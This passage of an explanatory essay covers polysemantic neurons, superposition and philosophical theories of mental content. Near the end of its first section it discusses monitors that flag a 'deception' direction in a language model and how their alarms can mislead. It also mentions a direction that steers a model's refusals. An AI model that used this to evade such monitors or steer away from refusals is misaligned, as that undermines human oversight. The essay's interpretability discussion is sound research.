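# Whether polysemantic and superposed features have determinate content

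## What are polysemantic neurons, and what is the question about their content?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds strongly to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. The standard early example is in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The question is what that unit's activity represents. It might represent cats and respond to cars by mistake, represent "cat or car", represent both cats and cars, or represent nothing on its own. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, met this question because they wanted to understand networks part by part, and units like this one make that harder. Philosophers of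 mind know an older form of it, the problem of how a physical state comes to be about one thing rather than another.

### The cat-and-car unit

Unit 55 had appeared three years earlier in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah and others on a method for finding out what excites a given unit. The method starts from an image of random noise and alters it step by step to raise the unit's activity. Each run yields one extreme picture, which can mislead. A single run suggested that another unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads, but more pictures showed that it responds mostly to the texture of fur. To get these, the researchers generated several pictures at once and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. For unit 55, the set showed cats, foxes and cars. The researchers acknowledged that rewarding differences can introduce irrelevant details, such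 as stray eyes, but it seems much less likely to introduce cars.

A unit can respond to things that look quite different without being puzzling, if those things have something obvious in common. One InceptionV1 unit in the 2017 article responds to many kinds of balls. Olah and colleagues traced the detection of dog heads through several layers and found separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which join in units that respond to either. They deny that the cat-and-car unit responds to any such common feature. It responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, they write, "not some subtle shared feature".

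The denial is plausible, but it rests on what people can see in generated pictures. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow that a network may use concepts people have no word for, and say only that the concepts behind a polysemantic unit appear unrelated "from a human perspective". Their definition requires not only strong responses but also that changing the unit's activity affect the network's behaviour in connection with both concepts. Pictures of what excites a unit cannot show this effect, so the published case for unit 55 is incomplete by this later standard.

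Polysemantic neurons matter partly because they seem to be common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons matching a single recognisable property seem rare in large language models. Polysemanticity also makes the connections between neurons harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five connections that nobody can examine separately.

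### Units, layers and directions

A network of this kind consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in many layers, replaces a negative result with zero. The unit's output is called its activation. A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' activations for one input, treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit.

With two units, this can be drawn on a graph, with the activation of unit 1 on the horizontal axis and that of unit 2 on the vertical axis. If a cat in the image moves the point one step right from the origin and a car moves it one step up, unit 1 tracks cats and unit 2 tracks cars. If both directions are then rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise while the axes stay fixed, a cat moves the point to (0.71, 0.71) and a car moves it to (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now responds to both cats and cars. Unit 2 has the same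 activation, 0.71, for both, so someone who watched it alone could not tell them apart.

The two units together still distinguish cats from cars, though. Multiplying each unit's activation by 0.71 and adding the results gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a car, up to rounding. A weighting of units like this one is a direction, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, and a single unit is the direction along one axis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar drawing to show that polysemantic responses can depend entirely on the choice of coordinates. In the turned drawing, both units respond to cats and cars, but there are still two directions, at right angles to each other, that each correspond to only one of them.

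Whether a unit's own axis deserves special attention depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues give the case of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand in for words inside a language model. One could scramble these lists with any reversible linear transformation, build the reverse transformation into the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically on completely different axes. A layer that sets negative values to zero unit by unit removes this freedom, and there it at least makes sense to ask what a single unit represents. (It also rules out the negative value in the turned drawing, which therefore fits only layers that allow negative activations.)

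A layer with two units can represent two directions without overlap. If a layer represents more directions than it has units, some of them must overlap, which is called superposition. InceptionV1 seems to contain an example. Olah and colleagues found a unit in one layer that detects cars, and the next layer spreads that information over several units that mostly respond to dogs.

### Vehicle and content

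Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any pattern of activations. The question about unit 55 needs a narrower sense that philosophers use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as an internal component of a system whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they fail the condition about function because nothing in the tree uses them to track its age.

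Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The first, which they label "representation", requires only that some decoder with access to the activations predict the feature's value better than a predictor without access. The second requires recovering the value accurately, the third identifying the direction itself, and the fourth substituting a reconstruction that preserves the network's behaviour. At the fifth level, interventions on the feature change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and at the sixth, the account predicts cases it was not fitted to. The philosophers' narrower notion of representation starts somewhere near the fifth level, while much of what interpretability papers report as "the model represents X" belongs lower down.

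A representation has a vehicle, which is the internal state or pattern that does the representing, and a content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the roads are the content. In neural networks, the word "feature" makes the two easy to confuse, as Williams (2024) showed by collecting quotations in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* Olah and colleagues write that "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which puts features inside the network, but they also write of units for "dog related features, including heads", which are outside it. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for things outside the network, such as "the color red, a left-facing curve, or a dog snout", but they also describe curve detectors as features.

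"Feature" is still used in both senses. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations. A survey by Shi and colleagues from the same year gives being written in French and mentioning a dog as examples of features. Neither usage is wrong, but an argument that switches between them can seem to prove that a structure has a certain meaning when it has only given the structure and the meaning the same name. It is safer to use "feature" for the structure in the network and "input property" for what that structure is about.

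The distinction between vehicle and content separates two difficulties about unit 55 that are easy to confuse. The unit may be a vehicle with peculiar content. Or it may not be a vehicle at all, and the vehicles may instead be directions that run across many units, with unit 55 contributing to several of those directions.

### What determinate content would be

A representation has determinate content if the facts settle what it represents. For example, Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things".

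The fur unit from 2017 shows why a unit's content is hard to determine even without polysemanticity. One photograph that excited it showed a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur. That response is a mistake if the unit represents dog fur, but correct if it represents a certain texture and colour. The same things excite the unit on both readings, so something else has to decide between them. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it as the problem of how a state can have determinate content when cases of error also cause it.

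A unit can have determinate content that nobody has found yet. Certain units in the early layers of InceptionV1 at first baffled Olah and colleagues, but turned out to respond to fine detail on one side of a small patch of the image and coarse detail on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. So the fact that people find unit 55 confusing is not enough to show that its content is indeterminate.

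The content of the cat-and-car unit could be indeterminate because no facts settle it. The middle bar of a digit on a digital clock lights up for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It helps to show each of these numerals, but there is no fact about which one it stands for. If the unit is like the bar, it is part of patterns that have content but has no content of its own.

Another possibility is that the facts settle several contents at once. The word "bank" has two definite meanings, a financial institution and the side of a river, and the rest of the sentence usually shows which is meant. A unit could be ambiguous in this way if later layers treated its activity as a sign of a cat when the neighbouring units were in one state, and as a sign of a car when they were in another. This differs from having the single content "cat or car", which would be odd but determinate, and which an image of either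 thing would satisfy.

Finally, the answer could depend on the purpose of the person describing the network. Williams and colleagues come close to this view when they reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs or whole organisms depending on what they want to explain, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues argue that, similarly, one division of a network may be useful for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. But their argument is about parts, and someone could accept many useful ways of dividing a network while still holding that, under each of them, the facts settle what the parts represent. The claim that content itself varies with the describer's interests is stronger and needs a separate argument.

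### From single units to directions

The first question is whether a single unit has a determinate content and, if it lacks one, in which of these ways. Because single units so often have mixed responses, researchers now look for directions, mainly with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active elements of a large learned dictionary. They hope to find clean directions behind mixed units, like those in the turned drawing. The second question is whether the directions these methods recover represent anything more definite than unit 55 does.

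Looking meaningful is weak evidence that a direction is one of the network's vehicles. The 2017 article reports that random directions in activation space often seemed interpretable, though less often than the units' own axes, and it cites earlier work by Szegedy and others in which random directions seemed just as meaningful as units. So a method can return interpretable directions without having found the network's vehicles. Interventions give better evidence, but it can still fall short. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that Arditi and others found in language models, which can be used to push a model towards or away from refusing a request. They note that this does not show that the direction is the only structure that represents refusal, or that it captures all of refusal.

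In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list the unclear nature of features among the most significant open questions. They also say it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful", which is close to asking whether the features are in the network or in a convenient description of it.

Whether these features have determinate content matters in practice because people want to read a model's internal states to learn what it is doing. Sharkey and colleagues name monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the goals of the field, and Barez and colleagues think that methods which look inside a model are most needed where its outputs hide its intentions. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a direction labelled "deception" becomes active, and it does so while a language model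 is writing a scene about a swindler. Williams and colleagues point out that fiction, jokes and role play contain false statements that are not lies. The alarm is false if the direction represents an intention to mislead the user, but if it represents deceit as a topic, the direction is working as it should and the label is wrong. If nothing settles which of these it represents, we can't say whether the alarm or the label is at fault. The monitor might still be useful if its alarms coincide with lies on the inputs people have tested, but on other inputs they have only the label to go by.

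## How can a layer carry more features than it has neurons?

A layer can carry more features than it has neurons if only a few of them are active at a time and whatever reads them can discard small errors. The usual way to make this precise is a model in which activation vectors are sums. Start with a list of d input properties, such as showing a cat or being written in French. For a given input, let f₁ be the value of the first property: 1 if it is present, 0 if it is absent, or some other number if it comes in degrees. Let f₂ be the value of the second, and so on. Each property has a feature direction in the layer, w₁, w₂ and so on, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its property:

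h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

If the directions form the columns of a matrix W and the values form a list f, this shortens to h = Wf. The matrix has one row for each of the layer's m units. A decoder is any procedure for estimating f from h. A network's later layers can act as decoders, and so can a program that a researcher trains on the activations.

The simplest decoder for the first property takes the dot product w₁·h, multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of w₁ and adding up the results. If w₁ has length 1, this gives f₁ plus interference from the other features, f₂(w₁·w₂) + f₃(w₁·w₃) and so on. The interference vanishes if the other directions are all at right angles to w₁, but this cannot hold for every feature once d is larger than m.

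### Two properties in one unit

The smallest case has two properties and one unit. Let the cat direction be +1 and the car direction −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. This needs a layer that allows negative activations. Suppose that 5% of images show a cat and 5% show a car, independently, so that 0.25% show both. One decoder uses ReLU(h) as its estimate for cats and ReLU(−h) for cars, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The table compares it with the best linear decoder, which can only multiply h by one constant and add another.

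| Image shows | Share of images | h | ReLU(h), for cats | ReLU(−h), for cars | Best linear estimate for cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| a cat only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| a car only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder makes an error only when an image shows both properties. The two values then cancel, and no decoder can tell the image from one that shows neither. Shi and colleagues work through this example for any probability p. They score a decoder by the share of a property's variance that it recovers, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect decoder scores 1. Here the average squared error is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the ReLU decoder scores about 0.95. The general formula is 1 −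 p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as the properties become rarer.

The linear decoder scores 0.5 no matter how rare the properties are. If its estimate for cats rises when h goes from 0 to 1, it must fall by the same amount when h goes from 0 to −1, even though there is no cat when h is 0 or −1.

Which properties can be decoded from a layer's activations therefore depends on the decoder. Researchers often test for a property by training a linear decoder on the activations, but a low score does not show that the property is missing. If the next layer contains ReLU units with weights of +1 and −1, it can detect both cats and cars from h. If it contains only the unit with weight +1, the rest of the network can respond to cats but not to cars, even though the first layer's activations are the same.

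Sharing the unit between cats and cars gives a lower error than using it for cats alone only if the properties are sparse, meaning absent on most inputs. If each property is present with probability p, using the unit for cats alone and always guessing the average for cars gives a total error of p(1 − p), while sharing gives 2p². Sharing is therefore better when p is below one third. At p = 5%, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 without.

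Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a layer each feature takes up. The capacity of feature i is the squared overlap of its direction with itself, divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with every direction, including its own:

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The cat and car directions each have an overlap of 1 with themselves and −1 with each other, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The total is 1, the number of units, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed that number. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a two-unit layer have a capacity of 2/3 each. The two turned directions in the earlier drawing have a capacity of 1 each, since they are still at right angles. Capacity depends only on these overlaps, so it is still 1/2 for cats and cars if each appears in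 half of all images, even though the ReLU decoder then recovers nothing.

### What small trained networks do

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce such an arrangement, using very small networks and made-up data. Each network compressed a list of property values x into a layer with fewer units, then reconstructed the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where Wᵀ reads along the same directions that W writes and b is a list of constants. Each property was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss weighted errors on some properties more heavily than errors on others.

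When all five properties were always present, the network with two units kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs like the cat and the car. At 90% it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never kept more properties than it had units.

The researchers explain this as a balance between the benefit of keeping another property and the harm from interference. Without the ReLU, the harm always outweighs the benefit. With it, if only one property is present, negative interference with the others does no harm because the ReLU turns it into zero, and a slightly negative b removes small positive interference too. Two properties stored in opposite directions therefore interfere little when only one is present. With two properties and one unit,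 the best arrangement changed abruptly from dropping a property to sharing the unit as the properties became sparser. In a larger experiment, with 400 properties and 30 units, capacities clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which correspond to properties arranged in pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their model and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

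Scherlis and colleagues studied a different small model, which computes a weighted sum of squares. Again, the most important features each got a whole dimension, the least important got none, and those in between shared dimensions. Sharing occurred only if the property values had a kurtosis (a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, large values) above 3. A yes-or-no property meets this condition if it is present on fewer than about 21% of inputs. The cut-off for cats and cars was one third, so the sparsity needed for sharing depends on the task.

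Properties in these models were mostly independent, unlike real ones. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks on text, where each property was the occurrence of one of 10,000 common words in a passage. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. The effect was strongest in narrow layers and in networks whose training penalised large weights. Interference here is partly useful information about which words go together, but it also makes the content of a direction less clear. In a passage that mentions December but not Christmas, the Christmas direction is partly active, and that activity could be a small error or a correct sign of the season.

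### How much fits

Prieto and colleagues also define superposition, and Shi and colleagues adopt their definition. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder recovers all of them to within a chosen tolerance. The superposition is linear if a linear decoder can do this and non-linear otherwise, as with the cat and the car at any strict tolerance. The definition does not require more features than units, so Shi and colleagues add a count of recoverable features per unit. For the cat and the car, the count is two with a ReLU decoder and zero with a linear one.

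A layer is limited by how many features are active at once, not by how many directions it contains. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and 10,000 directions of length 1. A classical bound from 1974 implies that some pair must overlap by at least 0.03. With a million directions, that minimum rises only to about 0.032. But the interference from active features adds up. If 30 or so active features all interfere with the same sign, the error is as large as the signal. If their signs vary at random, most of the error cancels, and it takes closer to 1,000 active features to produce an error that large.

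This rough calculation agrees with theorems in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) about when a decoder of the 2022 form can tell which yes-or-no properties are present. For well-spread directions and random inputs, the decoder almost always succeeds if the number of properties present is at most on the order of m/log d. For a guarantee that covers every possible input, the limit falls to the order of √m. So a layer a hundred times as wide can handle roughly a hundred times as many active properties on typical inputs, but only ten times as many in the worst case.

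When a layer has more features than neurons, different combinations of features can produce the same activations. For example, if two units represent red, green and blue along directions 120 degrees apart, a dark red produces exactly the same activations as a medium salmon. The salmon contains all three primaries, so it can be ruled out only by assuming that at most two are present at once.

These limits also depend on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and others that a linear decoder which works for every combination of k active features needs a layer width that grows almost as k². A decoder that searches for a sparse combination of features matching h can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to k. The next layer of a network computes weighted sums and ReLUs instead of searching this way, so the ReLU theorems are probably a better guide to what a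 network can use.

Computing new features takes more neurons than storing existing ones. A layer of m neurons can store a number of sparse yes-or-no features that grows exponentially with m. But Adler and Shavit (2024; also reviewed by Shi and colleagues) showed that for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth and limited precision can compute at most about m²/log m new features, a limit still far above m.

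### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that activation vectors are sums of feature directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this is true of trained networks, at least approximately and on typical inputs. Elhage and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two claims, that a network's representations can be described in terms of parts that make sense independently and that each part is a direction. They cite the well-known result that the word embedding for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", is roughly the embedding for "queen". They also argue that we should expect networks to use directions, because a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step.

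The hypothesis has a weak form, that networks represent some properties this way, and a strong form, that they represent all of them this way. Sharkey and colleagues report counterexamples to the strong form. Superposition requires only that the weak form hold for the features in question. The weak form does not imply superposition, because a layer might represent fewer properties than it has units.

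A more serious difficulty for determinate content is that the superposition hypothesis is relative to a list of properties. In a toy model the experimenter writes the list, so there is no dispute about what each direction stands for. Nobody has such a list for a trained network, and recovering one from the activations, as sparse autoencoders are meant to do, is a separate problem. Elhage and colleagues considered three ways of deciding what belongs on the list. Allowing any function of the input would include "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of features. Allowing only properties that people understand would exclude anything unfamiliar that a network discovered. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It makes cats and cars separate features if a larger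 classifier would separate them, but it is not obvious why a fact about a different network should settle what unit 55 represents.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

Superposition is one of several causes of polysemantic units. Another is rotation, as in the turned drawing. Scherlis and colleagues mention rotation as a separate cause but set it aside.

Chance can also put several features on one unit. Lecomte and others (2024) studied networks with at least as many units as features, so every feature could have had its own unit. In Shi and colleagues' account, the random weights at the start of training can steer several features towards the same unit, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, adds that a constant fraction of features collide in this way even when neurons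 outnumber features. Because features on a single unit have overlapping directions, these cases can meet the 2026 definition of superposition, even though a shortage of units did not cause them.

A code can also be non-linear. Suppose unit 1 is active when an image shows a cat, and unit 2 is active when it shows a cat or a car but not both. Unit 2 looks like a typical polysemantic unit. The image shows a car exactly when one unit is active and the other is not, so the two units encode both properties without error, but no direction corresponds to cars. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks could use non-linear codes, with several layers to read them, but think such codes are generally inefficient.

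Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron appears to respond to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may share a word form. A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" would count as responding to two concepts, although it might be responding only to the word.

### Evidence from trained language models

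Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect features including 21 compound expressions such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many neurons that seemed to detect one of these expressions perfectly also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences when tested on much more text. Adding the activations of three such neurons nevertheless separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

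Only one word sequence of a given length can end at a given word, so few word-sequence features are active together, which makes them well suited to superposition. The researchers also found large input weights combined with strongly negative biases in the early layers, as their idealised model of superposition predicts.

Still, combining several mixed neurons would also give a clean signal if the features lay along directions at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes. Twenty-one expressions are far fewer than the neurons in a layer, so the probes alone do not show that the layer has more features than neurons. The case for superposition depends on the further, quite plausible claim that the layer detects many thousands of sequences. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a probe that needs several neurons may have found a feature made of simpler ones. For example,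 a model could represent living female footballers with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football.

They also found neurons in the middle layers that seem to have a single meaning, such as one for French text. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model, with little effect on other text, but by only 0.2% in the largest. So superposition does not seem to affect all features equally. However, the researchers say it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because it may also respond to something very rare.

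The last step of a language model, where the network scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible continuation, provides indirect evidence. The number of items is known and is much larger than the width of the layer. Liu and others (2025) predicted from a toy model with heavy superposition that the error would fall in inverse proportion to the width, an exponent of 1. Shi and colleagues report that the fit to real models gave an exponent of 0.91, but they note that the fit treats vocabulary items as the features and does not measure the intermediate layers.

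It therefore seems very likely that large networks use superposition, but it is much less clear how many of their polysemantic units result from it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) said only that superposition may cause some of them, and Shi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no one has measured how much each competing cause contributes in a trained model. The evidence from InceptionV1 is weaker than the evidence from language models, because features at right angles to each other, but not aligned with individual neurons, could also spread the car detector's information over dog units.

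## Why is it hard to say what a state represents when several things set it off?

The causes of a state usually include things that it does not represent, and we cannot tell which ones those are from a list of causes. Suppose that horses regularly set off a state in someone's mind. Philosophers name such states in capitals after their supposed content, so call it HORSE. On a dark night, a cow sets it off too. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse, which is true only if HORSE means "horse". If it means "horse or cow on a dark night", the person has made no mistake, because there was a cow there on a dark night.

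Fodor gave this disjunction problem its best-known form in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He was criticizing the view that a state represents its causes. In the crudest version, a state represents whatever causes it, so HORSE can never be wrong. Any cow that sets it off becomes part of its content, and every apparent error counts as a correct response. This can't be right, because the belief that today is sunny is false on a dull day, and a state that would be correct in any weather would be a different belief.

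The problem remains if we define content by correlation instead of causation. Suppose the state HORSE occurs 100 times, 95 times because of a horse and 5 times because of a cow in the dark. "Horse" fits 95 of these occurrences, while "horse or cow in the dark" fits all 100. Adding another "or" to a description never lowers the share of occurrences it covers. Likewise, an interpretability researcher could keep widening a unit's label until it covered every input that excites the unit.

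A state can also have unwanted causes when nobody has made a mistake. The question "What do jockeys ride?" can set off HORSE with no horse nearby, and so might a drug or an electrode. Even when a horse is the cause, it acts through light and a pattern on the retina, and it has causes of its own. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, raised this problem for neuroscientists, who he thought mostly assume a simple causal theory. He pointed out that a dog's ancestors are among the causes of the state that represents the dog. A theory of content has to exclude all these causes from what the state represents, and it can't appeal to meaning to do so, because meaning is what it is supposed to explain.

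One remedy is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. But Fodor asked why the content would then be "horse" and not "horse in good light". And even if the state means "horse" by day, we still have to explain why it keeps that meaning at night, when it could mean "horse or cow".

### Information and the learning period

Fred Dretske based his 1981 theory of content on information. A state carries the information that a horse is present if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that a horse is present is 1. Information in this sense is never false, but content can be, so the two must differ. Goldstein and Levinstein (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026) summarise the theory as holding that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the period in which the subject learned it.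 A cow can later set off the state HORSE without changing what it represents.

Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning from having learned. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on its usual meaning. His more damaging objection is that a cow on a dark night would also have set off HORSE if one had appeared just before the learning period ended. The learner had therefore acquired a tendency to respond to both horses and cows on dark nights, and it is not obvious why the absence of such cows from the lessons should exclude them from the content. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "horse" would explain the content of one mind by the content of another.

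For an artificial network the first objection is weaker, since training usually stops at a definite point. The second still applies, because an image classifier would respond to a dark cow in the same way just before and just after its last training step. But classifiers are trained on labelled images. If the dark cow had been in the training set with the label "cow", the mismatch with the network's output would have changed the weights, whatever anyone intended at that moment. A defender of Dretske could use this to answer the second objection, at least for networks that learn from labelled examples.

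Dretske later changed the theory, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He applied this to marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat is also downwards, away from oxygen that would harm them. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacteria can draw them up into water where the oxygen kills them. In that case the magnets have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is if their function is to indicate it, but they have worked correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The history of the bacteria supports both descriptions, because the magnets helped them find safe water by following the field.

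Dretske answered that determinate content requires a creature that can keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could take that thing's place. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, and the list is then complete. If a network's weights no longer change after training, its list is complete when training ends.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

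Fodor's own solution relies on counterfactuals, which are facts about what would happen if things were different. Cows set off HORSE only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too, since they set it off only when someone mistakes them for horses. But if cows stopped setting it off, perhaps because the person's eyesight improved, horses would still set it off.

On this theory, HORSE means "horse" if there is a law that horses cause HORSE, and every other law connecting something to HORSE depends on that one but not the reverse. The dependence has to hold at a single time. Without this condition, a dog's salivation might mean "food", because a bell makes the dog salivate only as a result of earlier meals.

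The theory handles the cow well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories lists several serious objections. An electrode could trigger HORSE in someone even if horses did not, so the electrode's connection to HORSE does not depend on the connection between horses and HORSE. Researchers can do the same to an artificial network by setting a unit's activation directly.

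The steps between the horse and the state also cause trouble. Suppose, unrealistically, that horses set off HORSE only by producing one pattern on the retina. If horses changed their appearance, the pattern would still set off HORSE, but if the pattern stopped setting it off, horses would no longer set it off either. By Fodor's test, HORSE would mean the pattern. In reality, many patterns set off HORSE, and breaking the connection with any one of them leaves the others intact, so there may be no basic law for the rest to depend on.

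It is also unclear why the connection with cows should depend on the connection with horses. If we say it does because the person mistakes cows for horses, we assume that HORSE already means "horse".

### The frog and the fly

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander look to natural selection instead. Theories of this kind, called teleological theories or teleosemantics, start from the functions of biological parts. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function. Because a part can fail to perform its function, functions allow for error without appealing to meaning.

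The standard example is the frog, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things and so catches flies. Natural selection shaped this mechanism, but philosophers still dispute the content of the state that triggers the tongue. On Millikan's theory, every representation has a system that produces it and one that uses it. Its content is the condition that had to hold for the user to do its job on the past occasions that explain why such users exist. For the frog, the user is the tongue mechanism, its job is feeding the frog, and the condition is that food is present, so on this theory the state means "frog food here".

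Neander looks at the system that produces the state. Selection preserved the frog's response to things that are small, dark and moving, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. Selection couldn't have preserved a sensitivity to whether something is nutritious, because no frog ever had one. Neander excludes nearer causes, such as patterns of light, by adding that the visual system responds to them as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

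These contents count different snaps as mistakes. The table shows the consequences for four things that might set off the tongue.

| If the state means | fly | edible beetle | lead pellet | experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct | error |
| fly | correct | error | error | error |
| frog food | correct | correct | error | error |

(The last column is realistic. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage do try to catch the experimenter's hand, and even their own limbs.)

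Fodor objected that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all and only the small, dark, moving things in a frog's pond were flies, a frog that snapped at one would snap at the other, and either description would explain its success equally well. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains the usual reply, which is that selection depends on causes, so it preserved hearts for pumping and not for thumping. This reply is right about hearts, since thumping did not help animals survive, but it does not settle the frog's case, because the fly's look and its food value both helped to feed the frog.

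Millikan and Neander each get a determinate answer by choosing one part of this causal history. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes problems with both choices. Ancestral frogs didn't benefit from catching infected flies or flies next to a hungry crow, so critics say Millikan's theory makes the content absurdly specific, something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that no signal reaching the frog's eye carries that information, so the visual system can't have the function of conveying it.

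Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to raise a different objection. A mutation makes them enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at red things, which keeps them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in them means that there are no predators, even if no living kimu has ever seen a predator or would recognise one. On Neander's theory it means "red", which is more natural, but her theory covers only perception. Thoughts about tomorrow are a problem for any theory on which a state represents its causes, because tomorrow has never caused anything.

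Several philosophers have proposed other contents for the frog's state, including "fly" and "small, dark, moving food". David Papineau once held that it has no determinate content, though he later changed his mind. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a paper on the same problem, reports that some of the most important objections still have no satisfactory answer after thirty years. A history of selection may not pick out one content unless a theory also specifies which part of that history counts.

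### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines selection with use, starting from the outcomes a system achieves. An outcome is one of the system's task functions if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and circumstances, and if evolution, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised it. Design can take the place of this history. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature drops doesn't meet the first condition, but one that also closes them in fading light barely meets it.

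The system must also achieve its outcomes through internal components that have an exploitable relation to the world. This can be a correlation, or a match between relations among the components and relations among things outside, as on a map. The relation that explains how the system performs its task function determines the component's content.

Suppose a system has learned to sort horses from other animals, and that HORSE occurs 100 times as before. HORSE correlates perfectly with "horse or cow on a dark night", but this doesn't explain why the sorting succeeds. The sorting succeeds on the 95 occasions when a horse is present and fails on the 5 when a cow is, so the content is "horse" and the responses to cows are errors. The content depends heavily on the task. If the system had learned to find large animals and steer around them, its responses to cows would be successes too, and HORSE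 would probably have a broader content.

Shea's theory does not require separate producers and users of representations, which suits networks where each layer is both. Some critics think his conditions are so easy to meet that too many systems count as having representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that the theory may inherit the problem of overly specific contents from Millikan's.

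### Training as a source of function

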